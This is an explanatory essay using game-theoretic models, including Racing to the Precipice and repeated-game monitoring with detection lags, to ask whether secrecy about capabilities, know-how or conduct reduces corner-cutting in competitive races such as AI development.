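# Can restricting information solve coordination failures in competitive races?

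## Races to the bottom and what it means to restrict information

A race to the bottom is a competition in which participants cut corners because of what their rivals do or may do, and all end up worse off than if they had all held back. A race here is any contest in which finishing first or staying ahead brings a large share of the reward, such as a patent or a military lead. Cutting corners means giving up safety or quality to go faster. Drug companies, newspapers, arms programmes and the companies competing to build advanced AI can all fall into such races.

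Rivals in a race react to news about one another, or to guesses when they have no news. For example, a company that hears a competitor will launch in spring may drop its last month of testing. Restricting information, either by withholding it or by releasing it late, might therefore reduce racing. The opposite is just as plausible, since a company that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and hurry anyway. Determining which is right requires some game theory.

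### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are working towards the same product. Each can take care, which means finishing its safety tests before moving on, or cut corners. Taking care is slower. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that ignoring safety is the quicker and easier way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive work. Assume the outcomes have the following values, with A's payoff first in each cell.

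| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners. Cutting corners gives A one point more in either case, so it is A's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both took care. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone, because a laboratory that switched to care by itself would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either laboratory could go from 3 to 4 by cutting corners.

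This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each better off confessing whatever the other does. Game theory usually assumes that each player knows how the other values the outcomes, but the entry points out that the reasoning above does not need this assumption. Each laboratory has to know only its own payoffs, which matters a good deal for any argument about secrecy.

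### When care can pay

The lone corner-cutter's payoff might be 2 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. This could happen if customers avoid a product whose maker skipped the tests, or if a short lead is worth less than everyone hoped.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts corners** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A now does best by taking care too, getting 3 rather than 2. If B cuts corners, A still does best by cutting corners, getting 1 rather than 0. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, mutual care and mutual corner-cutting. Both laboratories prefer mutual care. Games with several equilibria, where the difficulty is settling on the same one, are called coordination games, and this one is the stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, which Skyrms (2001) retells in *The Stag Hunt*, a party can catch a deer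 only if every hunter stays at his post, but a hunter who sees a hare run past will leave his post to chase it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory has two motives for cutting corners. It can gain by outrunning a careful rival (4 instead of 3), and it can avoid being the only careful one (1 instead of 0). Lowering the 4 to a 2 removes the first motive but not the second, so whether a laboratory takes care depends on how confident it is that its rival will. If A thinks that B will take care with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from taking care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from cutting corners. Taking care is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If the lone corner-cutter's payoff is *T*, the threshold is 1/(4 − *T*). At *T* = 2.5 a laboratory must be two-thirds sure of its rival. At *T* = 3 even certainty gives only a tie, and at the original *T* = 4 no degree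 of confidence is enough.

The two games call for different remedies. Laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma could promise to be careful, believe each other completely, and still both cut corners, so their payoffs have to change, through fines, liability, or sharing the prize. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is being careful may be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction between verification, which gives one party information about whether another keeps an agreement, and enforcement, which changes the payoff for breaking it. Evidence of care is itself information, so a policy of restricting information might remove what laboratories in a stag hunt need to cooperate.

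Disputes about real races are often mainly about which game they resemble. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state gains by racing to AGI, and they make their case by changing the payoffs in a table like the ones above. They start with the view they oppose, on which mutual racing is worth 2 to each side. They cut that to 1 because haste risks catastrophe, which gives exactly the prisoner's dilemma above. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because, they argue, the winner may fail to dominate the losers, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weak dominance and treats it as reason enough to defect. The game becomes a stag hunt only with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's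 last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, but that order itself depends on argument. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive military lead would raise the lone racer's payoff back to 4.

Both games may also occur within a single industry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios that sorts AI safety risks by the games they resemble, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Some formal race models start from neither game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better in each round than two safe ones, and a dilemma appears only when the players count the risk of disaster that builds up over the race.

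The two laboratories do not have to face the same payoffs. Suppose that A would get 4 by cutting corners alone and B only 2. B would then prefer to take care if A did. But B can work out that A will cut corners, so B cuts corners too. The Encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma because the result depends on B knowing A's payoffs and knowing that A is rational. B deduces what A will do without observing it, so a rule that hid A's behaviour from B would not prevent the deduction. If B somehow came to believe that A was careful, B would take care while A cut corners, and would get 0.

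### What a restriction can hide, from whom, and for how long

The term "information" is too broad to be useful here, and much loose argument about secrecy comes from confusing know-how, capability levels and conduct. Suppose two bakeries compete on the same street. Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe for sourdough. A bakery's capability level is how far it has got, such as the number of loaves it can bake by seven in the morning. Its conduct is whether it is cutting corners or holding back, for example whether it has stopped cleaning its ovens to bake that many loaves.

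The three kinds of information affect the payoff tables in different places. Know-how affects who can race at all and how long a lead lasts, so withholding it may alter the payoffs themselves. A laboratory that knows its rival's capability level can judge how much it might gain by skipping a test. The gain is large if the rival is a week ahead and perhaps nothing if the rival is five years behind. Knowledge of conduct affects *p*, the laboratory's confidence that its rival is taking care.

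In practice, one kind of information reveals another. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that merely showing something is possible can help others copy it, and gives the nuclear bomb as an example. Announcing a capability therefore also reveals some know-how, which is a problem for anyone trying to keep a discovery such as nuclear fission secret. Concealment can also reveal information, because a rival who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is worth having.

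It also matters who the information is kept from. A bakery hides its recipe from its rival. It would like to hide a bad hygiene report from the public, even if every other baker in town already knows about the problem. A baker may also keep information from himself by telling his staff not to report how long the rival's queue is, because he knows he would start rushing the dough.

These choices can have opposite effects. Suppose that the lone corner-cutter gets 2 instead of 4 because customers find out and leave. Hiding conduct from the public would then push the payoff back towards 4 and turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the rivals know about each other. Races seem to produce some of this secrecy on their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect an AGI race to encourage it, since each competitor wants to stop the others copying its ideas, and they list the loss of public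 scrutiny among the drawbacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the same concern about public debate.

Restrictions on information also differ in how long they last. A recipe can stay secret for generations. If two bakeries bid for a school's bread contract, each keeps its price in a sealed envelope only until Friday, when the school opens both. Neither bakery can undercut the other, because the bids are final by the time the prices are revealed. With most delays, however, actors can still change what they do after the information is revealed.

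### True information that does harm

Bostrom's paper is the standard treatment of the idea that accurate information can be dangerous. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazards he lists range from film spoilers to computer viruses, and only some concern competition.

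The simplest of these is the competitiveness hazard, in which a rival learns something and grows stronger by it without intending harm, as when a job goes to another applicant who knew more. Intellectual property hazard is the commercial form, in which a firm becomes less competitive because a rival has taken apart its product or hired away its staff. Where the rival does intend harm, Bostrom calls the risk an enemy hazard. He notes that military research creates this hazard even for the side that does the research, because enemy spies can obtain the blueprints and the inventors can face their own weapons in the next war.

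All three mostly concern know-how, and in all three the harm falls on the party whose information got out, whereas a race to the bottom harms everyone in it. A firm's excellent reasons for guarding its secrets support the expectation that secrecy will keep it ahead, but they don't by themselves show whether anyone will cut fewer corners.

Commitment hazard arises when a party's own knowledge makes its threats less believable. For example, suppose two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves first loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so his threat to keep going becomes believable. If the other driver sees the blindfold, he has good reason to give way. The blindfolded driver can win this way, but he makes the contest more dangerous.

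What Bostrom calls norm hazard is closer to the stag hunt. Some good habits survive only because people expect others to keep them. Honesty benefits people where corruption is rare but puts them at a disadvantage where it is widespread, so true news about how others behave can tip a society from the better state into the worse. With the stag-hunt payoffs above, an accurate report that many laboratories skip their tests could push *p* below one half and make corner-cutting the sensible choice for a laboratory that had been careful. This is a real argument for withholding information about conduct, but it applies only where those who are careful still believe that others are too.

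Ignorance of the future can also help. If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma without knowing when the series will end, each may cooperate now to keep the other cooperating later. If they know that round ten is the last, both will defect in it, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Since both can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Bostrom classifies this as an unveiling hazard, the risk of removing shared ignorance that an arrangement depends on.

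The Encyclopedia gives an opposite example, in which a lack of information causes the coordination failure. Twenty-five people support a proposal that needs thirteen votes to pass, and voting is some trouble for each of them. A supporter who knows that exactly twelve others will vote has good reason to cast the thirteenth vote. If she knows little about what the others will do, the dilemma returns: she does better to stay home whatever she supposes about them, and if every supporter reasons this way, the proposal fails.

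Bostrom catalogues such hazards without claiming that they generally justify secrecy. He leaves open how common or serious they are, and acknowledges that when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to release more. He adds that outsiders have often had good reason to distrust insiders who argue for secrecy.

A restriction on information solves a race only if the actors stop cutting corners while it lasts and do not resume when it ends. Two laboratories that can no longer copy each other's methods may both slow down but still skip every safety test, so the restriction delays the race without solving it. Or they may work carefully for a year while results are withheld, then start cutting corners again once the results come out and they see who is behind.

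## One-shot models: does ignorance of rivals make them more careful?

The simplest way to study secrecy in a race is to model each actor as deciding once how careful to be, and to vary what actors know about capability levels. Actors in these models don't see a rival's conduct before choosing or copy each other's know-how, so the models test only the effect of restricting information about capabilities.

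### When knowing more changes nothing

Suppose a laboratory does not know whether its rival is a week or five years behind. If cutting corners is the better choice in both cases, it is also the better choice when the laboratory is unsure which case it is in. The expected gain from cutting corners is an average of two positive gains, weighted by how likely the laboratory thinks each case is, so it is positive whatever the weights. Hiding or revealing the rival's position therefore does not change the laboratory's choice. This dominance argument rules out secrecy about capability levels as a remedy for any race that remains a prisoner's dilemma at every size of lead.

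The argument must include all the effects of cutting corners, including later harms. In the simulated AI race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, unsafe development is dominant in every round, but accumulated risk can still make safe development the better choice overall.

Information starts to matter when the best choice depends on the situation. Suppose a laboratory gains 1 by cutting corners when its rival is close, because a little speed may then decide the race, and loses 2 when the two are far apart, because the extra danger brings no benefit. A laboratory that knows the gap cuts corners only when the rival is close. One that doesn't know the gap must make the same choice in both cases. If it thinks the rival is close with probability *q*, its average gain from cutting corners is *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2, so it does so only when *q* is above 2/3.

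At *q* = 50%, an informed laboratory would cut corners half the time, while an ignorant one never would, because it would lose 0.5 on average by doing so. At 80%, an informed laboratory would still take care a fifth of the time, but an ignorant one would always cut corners, because it would expect to gain 0.4. Whether secrecy makes a laboratory more careful therefore depends on how likely the laboratory thinks it is that its rival is close. That estimate may be wrong, and an ignorant laboratory that puts the chance at 80% will cut corners even if its rival is years behind.

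Disclosing some of the information can reduce corner-cutting more than disclosing all or none of it. Suppose the rivals are close in eighty of a hundred races. An inspector announces "close" in fifty of those eighty and otherwise says nothing. The inspector is then silent in thirty close races and twenty distant ones, so a laboratory that hears nothing sees a 60% chance that its race is close and takes care. Laboratories cut corners in fifty races, compared with eighty under full disclosure and a hundred under full secrecy. But the laboratory must know the inspector's rule and trust the inspector to follow it, and an inspector who wanted to keep everyone calm would be tempted to stay silent even in the fifty races where the rule requires an announcement.

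### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) contains the best-known model of secrecy in a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk.

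A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. When *µ* is 0.2, the most capable team possible is only 0.2 ahead of the weakest, and the weakest can close that gap by giving up a fifth of its safety. When *µ* is 5, a team can overcome only the smaller leads by being reckless.

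Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium under three conditions. With no information, no team knows any capability level, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows all of them.

With no information, every team is in the same position and chooses the same safety level. For example, two bitter enemies (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) with *µ* = 1.5 both choose *s* = 0.75. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, here 0.75, so the team gains 0.005. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Neither team therefore has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 0.25.

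Under private information, weak teams take the most risks, because skimping on safety hurts a team only if it wins, and weak teams seldom win. In the same example, each team sets its safety at half its own capability. The more capable team always wins. The higher of two capabilities between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 0.50.

Under public information, the top team has to worry only about the second team, which trails it by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then the value of winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking becomes worthwhile once the leader's safety exceeds Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. In the running example the gap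 averages 0.5, but leads above 1 add nothing because safety can't exceed 1, so the risk is 0.52, slightly above a half.

In the general solutions below, *x* is a team's own capability, *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, and safety levels cannot exceed 1.

| What teams know | Safety level | Disaster risk at lower *µ* | Disaster risk at higher *µ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 0, once *µ* reaches *en* |
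| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), once *µ* reaches *k* |
| Every capability | Δ/*e* for the top team | 1 − *µ*/((*n* + 1)*e*) | 1 − *µ*/((*n* + 1)*e*) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/((*n* + 1)*eµ*ⁿ), once *µ* reaches *e* |

### Ignorance of oneself and ignorance of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. Of these two claims, their formulas support only the second in general. The risks below are calculated from those formulas for two teams.

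| Enmity *e* | *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The safest column is always the one in which teams don't know their own capability, and no rule about what laboratories tell each other can create that ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that such ignorance may seem unusual, but they point out that AI researchers knew their own resources and had little idea how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. That description was fair in 2013 but fits less well now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) bases its model on the gap between the capabilities AI firms have deployed and the more advanced ones they hold internally and often keep private. Such a firm knows a good deal about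 itself and less about its rivals, which is the private-information case.

A ban on disclosing capability levels therefore moves the teams from the last column of the table to the one before it. In the first row, this lowers the risk of disaster only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.50. In the second, it halves the risk. In the third, where enmity is milder and ability matters little, the ban raises the risk from 0.67 to 0.78.

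When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, whereas when they are private, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires all the other teams to be weaker still. As *µ* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Secrecy between rivals is therefore safer when ability matters a great deal. When ability matters little, most teams are weak by this measure and take large risks if they can't see each other, while a visible lead lets the front-runner be more careful. For two teams with *e* = 0.5, the formulas imply that public information is safer until *µ* reaches about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues say in the body of the paper that the order can reverse, and suggest encouraging teams to share information when both capability and enmity are low.

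Even complete ignorance reduces risk much less when there are more teams. If the first row had five bitter enemies instead of two, the risk would be 0.70 with no information and 0.75 with either private or public information.

### The cliff in the payoffs

Under public information, two exactly matched teams take no precautions, because any safety would give the other team a chance to get ahead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, offers an explanation for results like this. Suppose that whichever of two players spends more on speed is certain to win. A player who is slightly behind can then turn certain defeat into certain victory by spending slightly more. This is always worthwhile because it trades a tiny amount of safety for a large prize (in the post's words, "finite always beats infinitesimal"). The rival reasons the same way, so each drives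 the other to reduce safety further.

Without the cliff, extra effort on speed raises the chance of winning only gradually, and racing is no longer always the best choice. Under the condition the post derives, a player should shift effort towards speed only if the percentage fall in its chance of a safe outcome, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value it expects to lose if its rival wins. For example, a small shift might lower a laboratory's chance of a safe result by 2% and raise its chance of winning by 5%, a ratio of 0.4. If the laboratory would lose only 30% of the value it expects from its own victory when the rival wins, it should leave the effort on safety. A laboratory whose rival is much more careful may do best to shift effort from speed to safety.

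The post notes that the winning rule in *Racing to the Precipice* has this cliff, and that uncertainty about other teams' capabilities has roughly the same effect as luck. A team that doesn't know where the cliff is can't plan to land just past it. Ignorance may therefore help in the model mainly because it blurs a feature that real races lack. A comment under the post goes further, concluding that a little more information between teams is probably harmless, since nobody is sure who will win and a team that comes second can still capture a lot of value.

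### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) formally models this kind of luck. It keeps the capabilities, safety levels and enmity of the earlier model but limits the race to two states, and a higher score improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A state that leads by *d* in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), a logistic contest function. The number *m* is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the two-state version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which any lead guarantees a win.

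The effect is large when two states know they are exactly equal. A slight cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut, and balancing that gain against the added risk gives a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. At *e* = 0.9, the safety level is 1 (complete safety) when *m* is 2, 0.44 when *m* is 5, 0.22 when *m* is 10 and 0.04 when *m* is 50. As *m* grows, the result approaches the earlier model's prediction that equals take no precautions.

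Emery-Xu and colleagues then identify two opposing effects of disclosure. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the one behind has little hope of catching up and the one ahead has little to fear. States that learn they are close cut safety to get in front. Whether disclosure lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger, which depends on decisiveness. Luck reduces risk most among close rivals, because it takes away most of what they could gain from a tiny lead. It reduces risk less under private information, where much of the danger comes from states that think they are weak and gamble. As decisiveness falls, risk therefore drops faster under public information than under private information.

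Their main numerical example has *µ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9. Private information is the riskiest condition when *m* is below about 6, and public information is the riskiest above it. As *m* approaches zero, both states choose complete safety whatever they know. The average gap in capability between the two states is 0.48, and at *m* = 6 a lead of that size in score would win about 95% of the time. So disclosure is the safer policy in this example unless the state that is ahead is almost certain to win.

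The threshold of 6 is specific to those values of *µ* and *e*. Even above it, the harm from disclosure can be small. At the same *µ* and *e*, the formulas for a perfectly decisive race put the risk at about 0.495 under both private and public information, against 0.20 with no information. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public information is riskier than private information in such a race if *µ* exceeds ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*), which is about 2.42 at *e* = 0.5. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the earlier model's formulas already make public information riskier from *µ* = 1.67.

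Part of the original result still holds when luck is added. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that having no information, even about one's own capability, is always at least as safe as having private information, however decisive the race. They regard having no information as a lower limit on what states know, since real states are likely to have some idea of how to build the technology. Secrecy between rivals is something a government could actually impose, but their model mostly favours disclosure instead.

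In a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. As some evidence from practice, they note that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results and kept investing in safety. This is thin support, because nobody knows how much the laboratories would have invested had they published nothing. The model is also hard to apply. A regulator would have to know how decisive the race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to quantify. They also assume that both states know how decisive it is and agree on it. A state that wrongly believes the next small lead will decide the race will cut corners even though the outcome still depends largely on luck.

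### When the loser can cause a disaster too

In both models so far, only the winner's carelessness can cause harm. But a laboratory that finishes second may also have run dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight ranges from 1, as in the earlier models, down to one half, where both states count equally.

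Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous, because a state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, while caution still slows it down just as much. With no information and *e* = 0.9, equal weights reduce the chosen safety level to 55% of what it was. In a perfectly decisive race with *µ* = 1.44, that raises the risk of disaster from 0.20 to 0.56.

Under private information, weak states become more careful when enmity is less than total, because their safety now counts even if they lose. Moderately strong states become the most reckless, which adds to the overall risk because they win more often than weak ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers in such a race should focus more on capable actors, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. The possibility of accidents by the loser raises the danger whether capabilities are unknown, private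 or public, so it doesn't by itself justify secrecy.

### One move

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. But to explain how teams might reach the equilibrium, they imagine each team repeatedly lowering its safety a little in response to the others doing the same. Teams would have to observe each other's conduct to do this, and the model doesn't include such observation. If they could observe each other, they could also respond to a rival who became more careful.

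Fudenberg and Koh classify the model as a static game for this reason. In their own model, two firms can change speed at any time. Hiding capabilities until deployment makes it harder for the firms to sustain pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows. Secrecy that lowers the risk in a single decision may therefore raise it among firms that watch one another for years.

### Winner takes all

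In the earlier model, a losing team gets some value when *e* is below 1, but a team gains nothing by waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves. Competition can then lead to too little entry as well as a race to the bottom. Secrecy would have a different effect in such a market, because a firm gains from letting others go first only if it can see their results.

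The size of the disaster also matters. In the models above, a disaster is never worse for a team than seeing its most hated rival succeed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), drops that limit. Two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant fields, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. When the states are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing, the preprint's formulas imply that each state will stick to a mutual pause if its loss from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Doubling what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty, from 0.1 to 0.2, lowers that figure to about 0.8.

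This result does not show that secrecy promotes restraint. Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty in their model as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula it is the inverse of decisiveness, so a higher value means that luck plays a larger part in who wins. No state could raise it by hiding its progress. They conjecture that uncertainty about the gap between the two states would also widen the range of conditions that allow a pause, in line with Armstrong and colleagues, but they leave that for future work. The conjecture could fail for some values of *µ* and *e*, given how often the earlier model's result changes with them.

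### Equal teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team draws its capability from the same range and feels the same enmity towards the others, so under public information a wider capability gap always means more safety. This rule can fail in models where teams can differ in more ways. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology, finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report another result from the same line of work, that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Revealing a large gap between bitter enemies may therefore not make them more careful.

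A restriction that stops one firm copying another may also affect how many firms can compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models an industry with a fixed pool of resources and finds that dividing the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that extra teams always add to the danger when capabilities are unknown or public. Withholding know-how from potential entrants might therefore reduce the risk even in races where withholding capability levels does nothing, though neither model includes such a policy.

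### No agreements

Finally, the teams in these models can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which is a problem if the teams need an agreement to escape the equilibrium. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such an agreement to the model. Firms pledge to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI, and the pledge takes effect only if every firm signs. The pledge reduces effective enmity because the winner keeps less.

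Bova and colleagues compare firms that decide whether to sign an agreement before anyone knows the capability levels with firms that decide once all the levels are public. The informed firms are often willing to accept a wider range of clauses, and firms that signed in ignorance rarely want to withdraw when they learn their relative position. Knowledge of capabilities may therefore make a race without an agreement more dangerous but also make firms more willing to sign one. This is a reason not to judge secrecy by disaster risk alone.

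The comparison assumes that firms honour their pledges. Secrecy between rivals would leave each firm knowing only its own capability, but Bova and colleagues omit this case because it is harder to analyse. In that case, a firm's pledge would act as a signal, since a firm eager to share the winnings may not expect to win.

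## Models over time: why slow news of a rival's restraint sustains racing

In a race that lasts for years, a careful laboratory can start cutting corners if it learns that its rival already has. The prospect of that response may keep both careful, but only if each learns soon enough what the other is doing. The detection lag is the time between a laboratory changing its conduct and its rivals learning of the change. A rule that withholds or delays news of what laboratories are doing lengthens this lag.

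### Cheating before anyone notices

Suppose the two laboratories play the original prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round. The payoffs in each round are still 3 each if both take care and 1 each if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each laboratory takes care until it learns that the other has cut corners, and then cuts corners in every later round. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

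Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a laboratory puts on payoffs in the next round compared with the present one. At *δ* = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. A laboratory has a low *δ* if it is impatient or thinks the race may end soon.

A laboratory that starts cheating gets 4 instead of 3 each round until its rival finds out *L* rounds later, and 1 instead of 3 in every round after that. The weighted gain is (1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*) and the weighted loss is 2*δ*ᴸ/(1 − *δ*), so restraint holds only when *δ*ᴸ ≥ 1/3, meaning that a payoff in the round when the rival finds out is worth at least a third of the same payoff today.

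*δ* must be at least 0.33 with a lag of one round, 0.80 with a lag of five, and 0.90 with a lag of ten. A laboratory with a *δ* of 0.85 would therefore take care if its rival needed five rounds to detect its cheating, but would cheat if its rival needed ten. A bigger prize for cheating makes the condition stricter. If the lone corner-cutter got 5 instead of 4, *δ*ᴸ would have to be at least 1/2.

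Fast news doesn't guarantee restraint. If each laboratory expects the other to cut corners in every round, cutting corners is the best reply in every round, however quickly the news travels. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, credit John Nash with observing that patient players in an endless series of rounds can sustain cooperation by grim triggers. They add that such players can just as easily sustain permanent defection. A short lag makes care possible, but the laboratories still have to coordinate on it, as in the stag hunt.

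No finite lag rules out cooperation if the players are patient enough, because some *δ* below 1 always satisfies the condition. The folk theorem makes the more general claim that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the theorem to players who see each other's moves after a fixed delay, and *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends it to delays of random length. These results let the players be as patient as the theorem needs, so they may not apply to a company with eighteen months of funding left, which can't choose its *δ*.

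### When slower reports help

In the models so far, news of a rival's restraint arrives late but is accurate. If the news is also unreliable, delaying it can help sustain cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who see only noisy signs of each other's effort. In its model, when the partners are very patient, reporting the accumulated information sooner always reduces the possibilities for cooperation.

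Suppose, for example, that a monitor checks each laboratory every month and wrongly fails a careful one a tenth of the time. If the rival retaliates at the first failure, a careful laboratory has a 72% chance of setting off a race within a year. Now suppose the monitor still checks monthly but reports only at the end of the year, and the rival retaliates only if the laboratory failed at least six of its twelve checks. The chance that a careful laboratory sets off a race falls to about one in 1,850. If a careless laboratory fails 60% of its checks, the rival still catches it 84% of the time.

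If the monitor instead published results every month and asked the laboratories to wait until December before reacting, a laboratory that had passed its first seven checks could safely cut corners for the rest of the year, because failing all five remaining checks would still leave it below six failures. Keeping the running score secret removes that opportunity.

Price-fixing cartels face a similar problem, since each member gains by secretly selling more than its share. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* discusses cartels whose members hid their market shares from one another, even though they would seem to need exact figures to catch cheats. The cartels were already breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it can't easily explain the secrecy.

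This is a good argument for collecting reports on conduct before releasing them, but not for withholding them altogether. It gets weaker as the reports become more accurate. Pearce and colleagues find that when reports are perfectly accurate, shortening the lag has the same effect as making the partners more patient.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 preprint by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race that grows more dangerous as it goes on, unlike a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which nothing builds up from round to round. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the leader has gone. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and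 they keep earning from what they have built.

A firm whose rival has already stopped should go on if another month of development would add 5% to its profits and carry a 3% risk of losing everything, but it should stop if the risk has reached 6%. The same reasoning applies when both firms are still advancing, are equally advanced, and have just reached the point where the gain no longer exceeds the risk. If one stops, the other sees this, is now in the lone firm's position, and stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither has a reason to go further. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never advances past this point in any equilibrium, provided each firm sees at once when the other stops and both know that both are rational.

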